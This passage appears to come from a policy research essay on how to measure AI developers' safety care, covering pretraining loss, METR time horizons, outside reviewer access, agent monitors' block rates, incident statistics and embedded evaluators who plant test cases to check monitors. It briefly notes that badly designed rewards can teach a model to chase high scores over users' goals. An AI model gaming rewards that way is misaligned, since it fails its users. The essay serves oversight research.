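The first three models had almost the same loss but very different capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable.

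Pretraining loss is still informative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and other developers use different data and units. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) also notes that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

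A limit on pretraining loss could increase deployment risk. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that developers would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its users want.

### Measuring capability directly

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures the result of investment rather than the amount spent, so it can rise without more spending if a developer finds a better method.

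Time-horizon estimates are imprecise for the strongest models. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR couldn't easily find its upper limit. METR has since introduced harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. Tests with clear answers also reveal less about work in which goals change or people disagree about the result.

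Epoch AI combines capability scores with compute data to estimate how much progress came from more computing power and how much from better software. This distinction would help a study of financial slack, because a developer can spend new funding on chips immediately but may take longer to produce new methods with it. A study that measured only capability could attribute an improvement to the funding when researchers had already discovered it.

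Staff numbers are becoming less informative as AI does more research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard way to make this estimate, and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

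### Measuring care before and after release

Testing time is a useful measure only alongside a record of what the testers did. Automated tests are less likely than experts to find new dangers, so researchers should count hours of expert testing separately. They should also compare models with similar new capabilities.

Counting known problems at release makes developers that look harder for them appear riskier. Outside testers could reduce this bias by rating how serious each problem is before the developer chooses a release date. Researchers could then count the serious problems that the developer had neither fixed nor contained by release.

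Outside reviewers may receive anything from a few answers to a large part of a company's internal data. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a later assessment, from August to October 2026, METR also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report.

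This fuller access gave METR grounds to question a specific judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A yes-or-no measure of outside access would not distinguish an outsider who can check whether models have crossed such a threshold from one who sees only the final report.

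Measures of internal use before evaluation should count agent-hours as well as days. If 30,000 agents use a new model for two days, they use it for 1.44 million agent-hours, while ten test agents running for two weeks use it for only 3,360. Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Under such a law, researchers could compare the assessment date with the date agents first did ordinary work.

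Incident counts have the same reporting bias that Rose found at airlines. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion. This block rate isn't an accident rate, because a monitor may block harmless actions and miss dangerous ones. A stricter monitor could raise the block rate even if the agents behaved better.

A second system at Anthropic reviews agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, which Business Today puts at one or two in every thousand. It therefore processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, but sends only about 50 cases to people. A comparison of two developers' incident rates would need to account for differences in how much of its agents' work each developer checks.

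### Comparing developers before and after

A study could compare the change in a developer's testing after a funding round with the change over the same period at rivals that raised no money. Suppose the funded developer cuts expert testing from 40 days to 30, while its rivals cut theirs from 40 to 36. Subtracting the rivals' four-day cut from the developer's ten-day cut suggests that the funding caused a cut of six days.

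But the rivals may have cut their testing because they feared the newly funded developer. If they would otherwise have kept all 40 days, the money reduced testing by ten days at the developer that received it and by four at the others. This problem is serious in AI because every large developer watches the rest. Researchers could partly address it by checking whether close competitors changed their testing more than developers in other markets did.

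Because developers may raise money for projects they have already planned, researchers should look for changes before a funding round as well as after it. They should also compare developers that sought similar sums at similar times but got different amounts, especially when the difference came from a change in the market rather than in either developer.

A study of Anthropic's public offering could easily misdate the company's decision to delay training. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company went public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its October 26 filing, a delay of more than a month. The offering can't have caused an earlier decision, although the expectation of new money might have influenced it.

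A public offering also makes a developer disclose more. If its reported incidents doubled afterwards, the cause could be new legal duties to disclose rather than more danger. Researchers should compare internal records from both periods, or use measures the developer already published before the offering.

Chip export restrictions allow another comparison because they can reduce a developer's computing power without reducing its cash. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that rely heavily on American chips with those that have other supplies. If the affected developers test less while their finances stay the same, a shortage of chips is a better explanation than a shortage of money. American developers would be a poor comparison group because restricting their Chinese rivals also changes the competition they face.

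For a study covering many releases, a basic model would be

care = developer's usual level + common change over time + *b* × slack + *c* × race position + *d* × capability + other influences.

Here *b* measures how care changes with slack when race position and capability stay the same. It doesn't measure slack's total effect on harm, since money also buys capability and lets a developer serve more users. Researchers would need separate estimates of those effects to use the harm formula.

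### Too few serious incidents

Even good incident data would take years to accumulate. Suppose researchers followed ten developers for five years, and each averaged 0.5 serious incidents a year. They would expect

10 × 5 × 0.5 = 25 incidents.

Now suppose that half the developers are rich and half are poor, and that one group has twice the other's incident rate. The expected counts are about 16.7 and 8.3. If the incidents are independent, the usual comparison gives

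*z* = (16.7 − 8.3) / √25 ≈ 1.7.

This is below the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance at the 5% level. Random variation could produce a larger difference in some studies, but a study of this size would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a twofold difference. For an 80% chance, it would need around 70 incidents, or 14 years of data at the same rate. Detecting a 20% difference would take roughly 190 years.

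These calculations are optimistic. If one flaw in shared software caused incidents at several developers, those incidents wouldn't be independent. If this clustering doubled the variance assumed by the model, *z* would fall to about 1.2. Developers would also probably change their models, owners and safeguards many times before a 14-year study finished.

Researchers can get more data by studying testing and access decisions instead of accidents. Ten developers that each released four models a year would provide 200 releases in five years. But releases from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so these 200 would provide less evidence than 200 releases from separate developers. If 30% of the variation in testing came from lasting differences between developers, a comparison of rich and poor developers would be about as informative as one based on 30 independent releases.

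Comparing each developer with itself over time would remove those lasting differences, but only if its finances changed enough during the study. Researchers would also have to show that the process measures predict harm. Otherwise, they might find that rich developers spend more days on testing but not learn whether the tests prevent harm.

### What embedded evaluators could collect

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, could record decisions before anyone knows how they turn out. For each model, they could log the planned training and release dates, the first internal use, the tests completed and any serious problems still unresolved. They could also log who approved the release and whether that person overruled the safety team. Such a log would address Tech Trenches' complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run the company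 postponed.

To study slack, evaluators would also need the cash forecasts and spending commitments that managers saw when they made each decision. Safety researchers might not be qualified to check these financial records, so an accountant should join them. Recording the forecasts at the time matters because a company that later raises $20 billion may look as if it had plenty of slack, even if its managers expected the funding round to fail.

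Evaluators could measure how well monitors work by planting harmless test cases. Suppose developer A's monitors catch 80% of them and developer B's catch 40%. If A detects eight real incidents and B detects five, their estimated totals are 10 and 12.5, so A probably has fewer incidents even though it detected more. This correction works only if the planted cases are about as hard to detect as real incidents, so evaluators would have to keep changing them.

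Full publication would make these records easier to check, but it could also help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate.

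Evaluators at different developers could agree on common definitions and publish summary figures, such as hours of internal use before evaluation and the share of planted test cases that monitors caught. A second group could check the calculations confidentially. Researchers could then compare developers without seeing their training methods, but developers would have to let evaluators publish unfavourable figures too.
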